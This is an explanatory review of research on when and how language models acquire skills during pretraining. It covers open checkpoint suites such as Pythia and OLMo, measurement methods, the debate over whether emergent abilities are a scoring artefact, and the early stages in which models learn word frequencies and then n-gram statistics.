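# Sudden and gradual skill acquisition across the pretraining checkpoints of language models

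## What are training checkpoints, and what can be measured on them?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it processes billions or trillions of words while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at a known point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume a run after a crash, and some publish the whole series. Other researchers can then give the same test to versions of the model from early, middle and late in training to see when an ability appears.

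The main question in this line of work is whether models acquire abilities suddenly or gradually, and whether an apparent jump comes from the learning itself or from how researchers measured the ability. The answer depends a good deal on which checkpoints exist.

### A training run in outline

Most of these models are trained to predict the next token. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Loss is the average surprisal of the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

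At each training step, the model processes a fixed quantity of text, called a batch, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. It usually rises during a short warm-up and falls later. Lowering it towards zero at the end of a stage is called learning-rate annealing. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of its data.

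The number of tokens a model has seen is the number of steps times the batch size in tokens, which varies across models. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens in the Pythia models, 4.2 million in the 7-billion-parameter (7B) OLMo 2 model, and 8.4 million in the 13B and 32B OLMo 2 models. Step 1,000 therefore falls after roughly 2, 4 or 8 billion tokens, so comparing the families requires converting steps to tokens. Even token counts are not exactly comparable, because the two families use different tokenizers.

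The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers transform. These intermediate values are called internal activations. They vary with the input text, even after training stops and the weights are fixed. Almost all the models discussed here are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens to draw information from. After the last layer, a matrix called the readout, or unembedding, converts the final activations into one score per vocabulary token, and those scores become the probabilities.

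Some questions can be answered just by looking directly at these numbers. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, ran 500 documents through successive checkpoints of a 7B model and recorded the activations at different layers. Typical activations shrank as training went on, while a few in the early layers grew far beyond their initial range. This finding is about numerical stability, but much of the research on skills also relies on running the same texts through many checkpoints and comparing what happens inside the model.

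### The open suites

For years, researchers had few checkpoints to study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the model families then available in *Pythia* and found that the model with the fewest checkpoints had 30 in GPT-Neo, 8 in BLOOM, 2 in OPT and 1 in GPT-2. Their own suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 for every model. Models of all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs the contents of any batch, so researchers can establish exactly what text a model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

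Control over the training data and its order also permits experiments. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with most pronouns in the data changed to feminine forms, and gender bias fell on the benchmark they had targeted. They needed the original data and order to attribute the difference to the pronouns.

Each original Pythia model comes from a single training run, so it can't show how much of its training history is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, with new random seeds for both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Computing costs limited these runs to models with 410 million parameters or fewer.

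The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released larger models trained on far more text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a long pretraining stage on mostly web text, followed by mid-training, in which a selected data mixture replaces the web text and the learning rate falls to zero. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) adds a third stage that extends the length of text the model can handle.

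| Suite | Sizes and runs | Tokens and stages | Checkpoints | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | About 300B; one stage | 154 per model: step 0, powers of two up to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1B tokens) | Yes |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M; ten seeds each | About 300B per run; one stage | Same 154 per run | Yes |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T for the 1B and 7B, 5.6T for the 13B, 6.6T for the 32B; pretraining, then mid-training | 7B: from step 150 (0.6B tokens). 1B: step 0, then step 10,000 (21B tokens) | Yes |
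| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9T of pretraining, 100B of mid-training, then 50B or 100B of long-context training | 7B: step 0, then step 1,000 (about 4.2B tokens) | Yes |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7B each | Amber mostly natural language; Crystal oriented to code and split into phases | Amber: 360, numbered by index rather than by step | Yes |
| GPT-2 replications | 124M and 355M; ten runs | About 209B | 600 per run | Yes |

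The MultiBERTs suite contains 25 separately trained copies of BERT, a masked model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that only five of the 25 runs have intermediate checkpoints, with 28 each, so the suite is much better for comparing finished models than for finding when a skill appears during training. Apertus, a recent family that includes a 70B model, is one of the releases that Ettinger and colleagues class as fully open because the developers published the data along with the weights.

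Models trained on public data differ in how many times they went through it. The standard Pythia models made slightly less than one pass through their training corpus, the Pile, while a second Pythia series made about one and a half passes through a deduplicated version. The GPT-2 replications trained on about 209 billion tokens, drawn from a corpus that *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts at 9 billion, which means more than twenty passes. Repeated text could therefore contribute to a late gain in those replications, but not in standard Pythia, apart from duplicates within the Pile.

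### What the checkpoints can date

If a model fails a test at one checkpoint and passes it at the next, the change happened somewhere between them, so checkpoints can only date it to an interval. In Pythia, the early intervals are small. For example, the checkpoints at steps 64 and 128 correspond to about 134 and 268 million tokens. From step 1,000 onwards, checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, which is still less than 1% of the run.

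Early checkpoints matter because models learn a lot early in training. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that Pythia models began to favour correct word forms before about 100 million tokens. They could not locate the same onset in Olmo 3, whose first checkpoint after initialisation comes about 4 billion tokens into training, presumably after the onset, but they could still see the later levelling-off.

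Many other releases have the same gap. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of early training, rejected TinyLlama because its first intermediate checkpoint comes after 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3 because its checkpoints are about 94 billion tokens apart. OLMo 2 7B was usable because it has several checkpoints before step 1,000, though it covers the first hundred steps far less thoroughly than Pythia does.

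The checkpoint spacing of OLMo 2 1B is unclear. Ai2's *OLMo*, the project's code repository, lists checkpoints "at minimum every 1000 training steps", which would give about 1,900 checkpoints for the 1.9 million steps of the model's first stage. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports only 267 for a 16-layer Ai2 model that appears to be this one, which fits a first-stage spacing of 10,000 steps much better. Ai2 later retrained the opening of the run and released it as *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. The rerun starts from the same initial weights, but Ai2 warns that it is not identical to the official run because large training jobs are not fully deterministic. The step at which a skill appears in the rerun is therefore good evidence of when it appeared in the official run, but the two may differ.

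Mid-training, at the end of an OLMo run, changes the data and the learning rate together, so either could cause a jump at that point. The final 7B, 13B and 32B models of OLMo 2 are averages of the weights from several mid-training runs. No single run passed through those weights, so an ability that appears only in the final model can't be matched to a training step.

Researchers often test only some of the available checkpoints to reduce computation. van der Wal and colleagues, in their accuracy tests, and Shirin Abkenar and colleagues both skipped from step 3,000 of Pythia to step 13,000 (from 6 to 27 billion tokens). In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used about twenty checkpoints per model, drawn from up to the first trillion tokens. This suits their study of the order in which skills appear better than it would suit a study of how abruptly they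 appear. A curve with so few points can look abrupt or gradual depending on where the points fall.

Checkpoint files can also contain errors. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 BLOOM checkpoints were byte-for-byte duplicates of one another. The study excluded both checkpoints in each pair because nobody could tell which label was correct. If kept, a duplicated pair would have looked like a stretch of training in which nothing changed.

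### Four instruments

The simplest test for grammar is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one detail, one grammatical and one not. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues gave models the opening "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." as continuations. They included the full stop because "book" alone might be the start of "book fairs", in which case a high probability would not be a mistake. If a continuation spans several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Random guessing scores 50%. The test works even on checkpoints that are far from able to follow instructions.

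A pair can measure something other than grammar, however. Given "This book is", the models favoured "my" over "mine". Shirin Abkenar and colleagues attribute this to the frequency of "is my" in the training text. Their test has only about thirty pairs, so a few such cases can move the average.

Surprisal can be computed from the probability of the correct word alone, without a wrong alternative for comparison. If a sentence calls for the word "dog", and one checkpoint gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 while a later one gives it 1 in 10, its surprisal drops from 6.9 nats to 2.3. Plotted over all checkpoints, these values form a learning curve for the word, and its age of acquisition is the step at which the curve passes a cut-off chosen by the researcher. Surprisal also captures partial progress that a right-or-wrong score misses, which is one of several ways the metric affects how sudden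 learning looks.

Both methods measure only the model's output. To train a linear probe, researchers instead record the model's internal activations on many labelled examples and fit a simple linear model that predicts the label from them. He et al. gave Pythia-6.9B openings such as "The keys to the cabinet" and trained a probe to tell from the last activations whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 512 the probe was nearly perfect, but the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance.

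Their explanation rests on the readout, which has to be learned like everything else. A token's score is the product h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the token's row in the readout matrix. Between two checkpoints the score changes by

Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

so output can improve because the activations changed, because the readout did, or because of both together, and the output alone cannot show which. A date from minimal pairs or surprisal may therefore mark the moment when the model could express a distinction, some time after its activations contained it.

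A probe can learn to map even random activations to labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's training more than the model's. To guard against this, van der Wal et al. penalised complicated probes and compared them with probes on the untrained network. He et al. kept examples that shared a noun on the same side of the split between training and test data, and checked that neither the prompt's words nor random numbers were enough to predict the labels. Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

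Patching tests what a model uses. Researchers insert a component from one checkpoint into another and see whether behaviour changes. He et al. did this with the readout. When applied to activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B, the final readout chose the right verb form 92.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the step-1,000 readout. But when they rotated the final readout to line up with the earlier one, the gain vanished and accuracy fell to 56.6%, so this swap is weaker evidence than the probe.

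Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, patched attention between checkpoints of a Pythia model. Their prompt contained a sequence of numbers ending in 9, then repeated the sequence as far as 8, so the correct next token was 9. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the checkpoint just before, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the recorded one. When they patched the 16 heads that had raised the probability of "9" most, all at once, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the difference. Some of the heads attended to the previous token and others to the token to be copied, and the task needed both kinds.

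This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the intervention changed the answer. Its scope is limited, though, because Baherwani and colleagues selected the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then patched, and the earlier checkpoint already had everything else it needed. The experiment identifies what was missing just before the jump, but not what the model had learned over the preceding thousands of steps so that it lacked only a change in attention.

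## When is a jump in a score a sudden change in the model?

A score can jump between two checkpoints while the model's predictions improve steadily, and it can rise smoothly while the model learns one skill after another in quick bursts. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know how the researchers scored the answers, how far apart the checkpoints are, what the horizontal axis shows, what went into each average, and what format the model had to answer in.

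### Scoring rules

Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token in the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy on five-token answers is p⁵.

| Probability of each correct token (p) | Surprisal per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 8% |
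| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 59% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 5 points of accuracy, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 26. When p is low, progress barely changes the score. At p = 0.2, the model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it will almost always score zero on a 100-question test.

This arithmetic is the core of an argument about differences between small and large models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. They tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit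 addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, but when they rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy gives an item 1 if the correct option is more probable than every wrong one and 0 otherwise, so an item's score can change from 0 to 1 when the correct option's probability has only risen from 24% to 26%. The total score still rises smoothly if items switch at different times, but it jumps if many switch together.

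The argument also applies to checkpoints, with training steps in place of parameters. But a jump in score between model sizes is weak evidence about how any one model learned. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed BIG-bench tasks on which scores jump from one model size to the next and found that individual models learned them gradually, although scores varied a lot between checkpoints.

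Some replies to Schaeffer and colleagues are about what a score should measure. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei argues that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* illustrates the dispute with an athlete who jumps a little higher each week and one day starts to clear a one-metre hurdle. The post accepts that the underlying progress is smooth, but points out that many real tasks need a long series of correct steps, and that researchers may not know how to break a task into steps before some model has solved it. These are good reasons to care about exact match, but they don't show that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

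### Jumps under continuous scores

A jump between checkpoints would be evidence against the metric explanation if it remained when researchers scored the same items with a continuous measure and stayed steep on more than one horizontal axis.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried the first part in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss for checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Scores followed the same pattern on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and on two sets of maths word problems. For the two exams, the flat stretch and the turn remained when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct choice instead of accuracy.

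So thresholds can't be the whole explanation. But the remaining pattern was a turning point followed by a gradual climb, and the checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, too far to show an abrupt change. Du and colleagues report this check only for the exams; they scored the word problems by exact match.

A continuous score can also mislead. Du and colleagues' second one, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. It was already falling before the turn, but they warn that a fall need not mean progress. On four-option questions, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers.

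*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored small addition models by the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously, instead of by exact match. Models trained from different seeds still fell into two separate groups, so thresholding did not create the division. However, comparing seeds cannot show how quickly a run passes from one group to the other. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous statistics such as word length and vocabulary during training, and several of them shifted abruptly at the same time.

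The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but not all. According to the review, it is an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

### Checkpoint spacing and the horizontal axis

Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) apart, so a change that took 50 steps looks the same as one that took 900 if both fall between consecutive checkpoints. The gap gives an upper limit on how long the change took. Narrowing that limit requires saving more checkpoints, for example by resuming the run from the earlier checkpoint with the same data.

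How sudden a rise looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. The Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps. If a chart shows training from step 1 to step 143,000 on a logarithmic axis, the first 1,000 steps fill 58% of the width, though they are only 0.7% of the training. A rise between steps 100 and 200 then looks as steep as an equal rise spread over the second half of the run, because each spans one doubling of the step count and takes up about 6% of the width. On a linear axis, the early rise looks almost vertical, while the late one slopes gently across half the chart.

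Both charts are accurate. The logarithmic one shows how fast a skill arrived relative to the training before it, and the linear one shows how much text it took. Calling a skill sudden is ambiguous without saying which is meant. Plotting against loss, as Du and colleagues did, adds a further distortion. Loss falls more and more slowly, so late in a long run a narrow strip of the chart may cover hundreds of billions of tokens.

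Smoothing, by contrast, makes a sharp change look gradual by spreading it over the surrounding checkpoints. Du and colleagues suspect that smoothing explains an odd stretch in the published curves of Meta's LLaMA models.

### What averages hide

If a benchmark covers 100 skills and the model acquires each one in a single jump, at times spread evenly over training, the average score rises in 100 small steps that look like a straight ramp on a chart. Averaging over seeds has the same effect if each run jumps at a different time. Seeing the jumps requires plotting a separate curve for each skill in each run.

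Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that the overall loss hides jumps throughout training. They argue that even the loss on a single example can hide several jumps, because predicting one token may depend on several skills. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss by example and by the direction in which the model's weights move.

At regular intervals in training, they find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply (the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives). For each example x and direction b, they then estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b:

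change in loss ≈ (slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b) + a correction for curvature

Adding these up over training gives one curve per example and direction. The researchers then use a clustering algorithm to group examples whose curves have similar shapes, and check what the examples in each group have in common.

The first test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, with measurements every 20 steps. Grouping the answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the cases that involved carrying a 1. In the purest of these groups, only 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the purest POLCA group. About 36% of the POLCA groups, but none of the ordinary-loss groups, had their sharpest turn after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened.

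They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, when the loss fell on phrases that rename a noun, it rose on similar-looking phrases in lists, and vice versa.

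The carrying result is stronger than the English one because Kangaslahti and colleagues knew in advance which tokens involved a carry. In the English experiment, they labelled the groups after seeing them. They also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along a given direction, on average roughly half of them. Their formula dates a breakthrough to the point of greatest acceleration. Every curve has such a point, so a date alone does not prove that a jump occurred.

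These jumps are in one component of the loss, while the total loss on the same examples often stays smooth. They are evidence that learning proceeds in bursts that the total loss can hide, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model suddenly became able to carry digits. The analysis would also be hard to repeat on Pythia or OLMo, because it needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

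### Answering with a letter

Multiple-choice tests measure both knowledge of the subject and the ability to answer in the required format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compares two ways of asking what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the letter format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz as A to D, and the model has to give "B" the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. Researchers compute the probability of each answer as a continuation, usually adjusting for length, and count the highest as the model's answer.

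The test format affects when a model seems to acquire knowledge. When Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU, its letter score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score was above chance well before that. Later, the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. Someone who saw only the letter scores would conclude that the model knew nothing about any of the 57 subjects for the first 400 billion tokens and then began to learn them all at once.

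Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated the format skill in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with a task that needs no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled with letters. Between steps 80,000 and 100,000, the accuracy of a related model, Olmo 0724 7B, rose from near chance to nearly 100%. Some checkpoints did well on this task while still doing poorly on harder tests. If the model's batches were about the size of OLMo 2 7B's, those steps correspond to roughly 340 to 420 billion tokens, which fits the timing from Gu and colleagues.

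This is one of the clearest jumps in the checkpoint literature, but it took 20,000 steps. Under the same batch-size assumption, that is over 80 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the tokens in a full Pythia run. The change was also less complete than it appears from accuracy alone. At steps 100,000 and 200,000, the model ranked the right letter first by a small margin, which kept growing with further training.

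The internals of fully trained models provide some evidence that choosing an answer and naming its letter are separate operations. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found that models select an option before the point where they must respond, then link it to its symbol.

The letter format may also explain part of the turn that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, since even a continuous score for the correct letter stays flat while the model can't yet answer by letter. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because RACE, a reading test they presented in a similar multiple-choice form, improved from the start.

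### Prompting, adapters and hidden abilities

A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. Researchers can look further by training an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the model's own weights frozen. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared three ways of getting early checkpoints to answer questions in a non-Latin script such as Thai or Bengali:

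- a prompt with two worked examples;
- a shift adapter, which adds one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, whatever the input;
- a LoRA, which adds a small trained correction to each weight matrix and can therefore change the activations differently for each input.

They trained each adapter on 160 questions answered by a finished chat model, and counted a script as produced if it appeared in most of 40 new answers.

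| Checkpoint | Prompt | Shift adapter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 1B tokens | 0 of 42 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 9B tokens | 16 of 42 | 5–6 | 40–41 |
| OLMo 2 7B, 105B tokens onwards | 30–41 of 42 | 33–42 | 40–42 |
| Pythia-12B, 2.1B tokens | 0 of 40 | 0 | 39–40 |
| Pythia-12B, 170B tokens onwards | 24–37 of 40 | 32–39 | 39–40 |

After 2.1 billion tokens, Pythia-12B could write nearly all the scripts with the LoRA but none with the prompt. Gröger and colleagues warn, however, that a LoRA can add an ability the base model lacks, and their follow-up suggests that it did so here. They kept only the average effect of the LoRA trained on OLMo 2 7B, the part that was the same for every input. This produced no scripts at 9 billion tokens and 37 to 40 at 105 billion. They conclude that the ability formed between those two points, and that the full LoRA had made up for its absence at the earlier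 one.

A separate test on finished models supports the warning. Gröger and colleagues chose a rule based on counting vowels, which a linear probe could not decode from the models' activations. The shift adapter stayed near the 33% expected by chance with three possible answers, while a larger LoRA reached 52% and 55% on two models. At least part of that gain must have come from training the LoRA.

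The shift adapter is a stricter test, but it can still memorise about 200 entries of an arbitrary table. The script test is also lenient. It only checks that an answer uses the right alphabet and isn't very short or repetitive, so an answer can pass without being good Thai. It is safest to conclude that success with a prompt shows an ability is present, while success with a LoRA shows only that the checkpoint can learn the behaviour from a few examples.

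### Checklist for reading a checkpoint curve

- Find the scoring rule. For exact match or multiple choice, look for the probability or loss on the same items.
- Check the number of test questions. With 100 of them, a score of zero is compatible with a success rate of 1% or 2%.
- Convert the gap between checkpoints into tokens, and treat it as the shortest change the chart can show.
- Redraw the curve on a linear and a logarithmic axis.
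- Look for separate curves by item, task and seed before calling a change gradual.
- If the test uses option letters, compare it with a cloze version or a task that needs only the letters.
- If the ability appeared only with an adapter, ask what the adapter could have learned from its own training data.
- Look for a change inside the model at the same point, preferably one that alters the answer when researchers patch it into an earlier checkpoint.

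## What do language models learn to predict first?

Language models first learn how common each word is. Their predictions then come to depend on the previous word and later on longer sequences, and match overall word frequencies less closely. Researchers have found this order in models of very different sizes and designs, though the timing varies.

### Unigrams, bigrams and longer n-grams

Suppose the whole training text were "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept". Three of its ten words are "the" and two are "cat". A word's unigram probability is its share of the text, so it is 0.3 for "the", 0.2 for "cat" and 0.1 for each of the others. A bigram probability also depends on the preceding word. "The" comes before "cat" twice and before "mat" once, so after "the" the bigram probabilities are 2/3 for "cat" and 1/3 for "mat". In general, an n-gram probability uses the n − 1 words before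 the one to be predicted:

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count of the full n-word sequence ÷ count of the n − 1 words before it

After "on the", the 3-gram (trigram) probability of "mat" is 1. The most likely continuation of "the cat sat on the" is therefore "the" under unigram statistics, "cat" under bigram statistics and "mat" under trigram statistics. Because these continuations differ, researchers can check which of the three statistics a checkpoint's predictions resemble most.

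### From common words to phrases

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters for *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. Each model had its own seed and data order, and they saved 222 checkpoints per run. After 100 steps (3.3 million tokens), 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions were coherent sentences.

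These samples somewhat exaggerate the early stages. Chang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so even a model that had learned word frequencies perfectly would have produced mainly its few most common tokens. Their other measure, the correlation between the models' surprisals and those of n-gram models, avoids this problem. The correlation peaked for unigrams at around step 1,000, then for 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-grams in that order. The stages overlap, since the models were already repeating short phrases when they most resembled a unigram model.

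Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on two kinds of artificial text. The unigram text consisted of words drawn at random according to their frequency in the training data, so frequency was the only useful cue. The bigram text preserved only the frequencies of word pairs. The models' loss on both fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256 (134 to 537 million tokens), earlier for the unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,024. This rise would be expected if the models had begun to rely on cues that the artificial text lacks.

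Loss on the bigram text later fell again, at least in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, the use of earlier text in a prompt to improve later predictions. In Pythia-12B, loss on this text began to decline over the course of a sequence only after step 8,000. Different seeds hardly changed the curves. A tenfold longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change their shape in two small models, so the warm-up is unlikely to be the cause of the stages.

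### The same stages in other architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) ran the broadest test, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, counting every seed and size separately, from models that included Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two sizes of GPT-2 replication. They also trained 18 small models: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV process text through a running internal state instead of attention. For each seed, all three kinds received the same text in the same order.

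The test items were words in natural sentences that did not occur in the training data. For each word, Michaelov and colleagues compared the model's log-probability with three simple predictors: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. They measured similarity with word vectors from a separate system. A linear regression then estimated the contribution of each predictor with the other two held fixed:

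log P(model) ≈ a × log P(unigram) + b × log P(5-gram) + c × similarity + constant

In the first phase, the frequency weight a climbs from near zero to its peak, the similarity weight c also rises, and the 5-gram weight b dips slightly below zero. In the second phase, the frequency weight falls while the 5-gram weight rises sharply. In the third, all the weights begin to level off. Larger models move further from word frequency than smaller ones.

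When the weight on word frequency peaked, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. The 98% comes from an early checkpoint that had learned little besides word frequency. The fit then worsened, especially for the largest models, but it never fell below 50% after the earliest steps (up to step 32 for most models). Finished models still gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities would warrant. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similar reliance on frequency when models compare entities.

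Among the 18 small models, log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more at every tested step from 80 onwards, across architectures as well as seeds. This shows that attention is not necessary for the early stages. Part of the agreement arises because any two models that have learned the same word frequencies will correlate strongly. Training stopped at 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, so the result can't show whether the architectures stay as close later.

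The order of the phases was much more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in the GPT-2 replications the smaller models entered them earlier. Counting tokens instead of steps did not make the timing more consistent, because the models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each step covered a quarter as much text. In the runs by Chang and colleagues, the unigram peak came after just 33 million tokens.

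### What a correlation with n-grams leaves open

A model can match 5-gram probabilities without storing a table of five-word sequences. N-gram counts predict ordinary text well, so any system that also predicts it well will correlate with them, whether it uses grammar, meaning or memorised phrases.

The n-gram statistics also overlap. Chang and Bergen's earlier paper, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), found that models moved closer to the bigram distribution while they were still learning unigrams. This was mostly because the two distributions are similar. Good evidence of a separate bigram stage appeared only when the models moved away from the unigram distribution and kept approaching the bigram one.

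N-grams are not always the best description of an early model, either. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared a small GPT-2 with a model that ignores the order of the preceding words. Early in training, the GPT-2 resembled this model more than any n-gram model, but later it resembled the n-gram models more. So the models seem to use the identity of the preceding words before they make much use of their order.

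For word frequency, there is more direct evidence of a mechanism. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for a single vector d that would produce the unigram distribution when multiplied by the readout matrix. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, no such vector existed at the start of training. Within a few hundred steps, the error of the best one had dropped by a factor of ten, along nearly the same curve for every size. The final activations can then be split into a multiple λ of d and a remainder, which gives

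P(word | context) ∝ P(unigram)^λ × (evidence from the context)

Word frequency has no influence when λ is 0 and counts in full when λ is 1. In trained Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as coherent text accumulated, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. Reducing λ by hand improved one Llama model's answers to maths problems, and increasing it made them worse. These models therefore fall back on word frequency when the context is uninformative, even after the early stage has ended.

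Similarly, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that Pythia models retained information about token frequency after they stopped predicting from frequency alone. The predictions of Pythia-410M were closest to the unigram distribution at step 256, and those of Pythia-1B at step 128. Both models' predictions then moved away from it, but linear probes could still read a token's frequency from the activations.

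Michaelov and colleagues cite separate work that found bigram circuits in transformers and showed that these circuits persist through training but become less effective. This would explain some of the match with bigrams, but there is no equally simple explanation for longer n-grams, including the later match with 5-grams.

### Learning curves of single tokens

Since averages can hide jumps, Chang and colleagues also followed one million individual tokens, each in its own context, through all five runs. They fitted a smoothed curve to each token's surprisal, in bits, and took five measures:

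- final surprisal, the mean over the last quarter of training;
- variability across steps, the standard deviation over the same quarter;
- age of acquisition, the point where the curve first gets halfway from chance to its own minimum (the next section discusses the version for whole words);
- forgettability, the sum of all the rises along the curve;
- variability across runs, the distance between the same token's curves in different runs.

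A token's frequency and its 5-gram probability predicted these measures far better than any other feature. The effects in the table come from regressions that adjust for other features, and all but those in the first two rows are small.

| Token or context | Learned | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Common token | Earlier | More stable, less forgotten |
| Token with a high 5-gram probability | Marginally later | More stable, much less forgotten |
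| Long preceding context | Later | Less stable |
| Context made up of common words | Earlier | More stable |
| Noun, compared with verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Later | Less stable, more forgotten |
| Punctuation | Early | Unstable, often forgotten |
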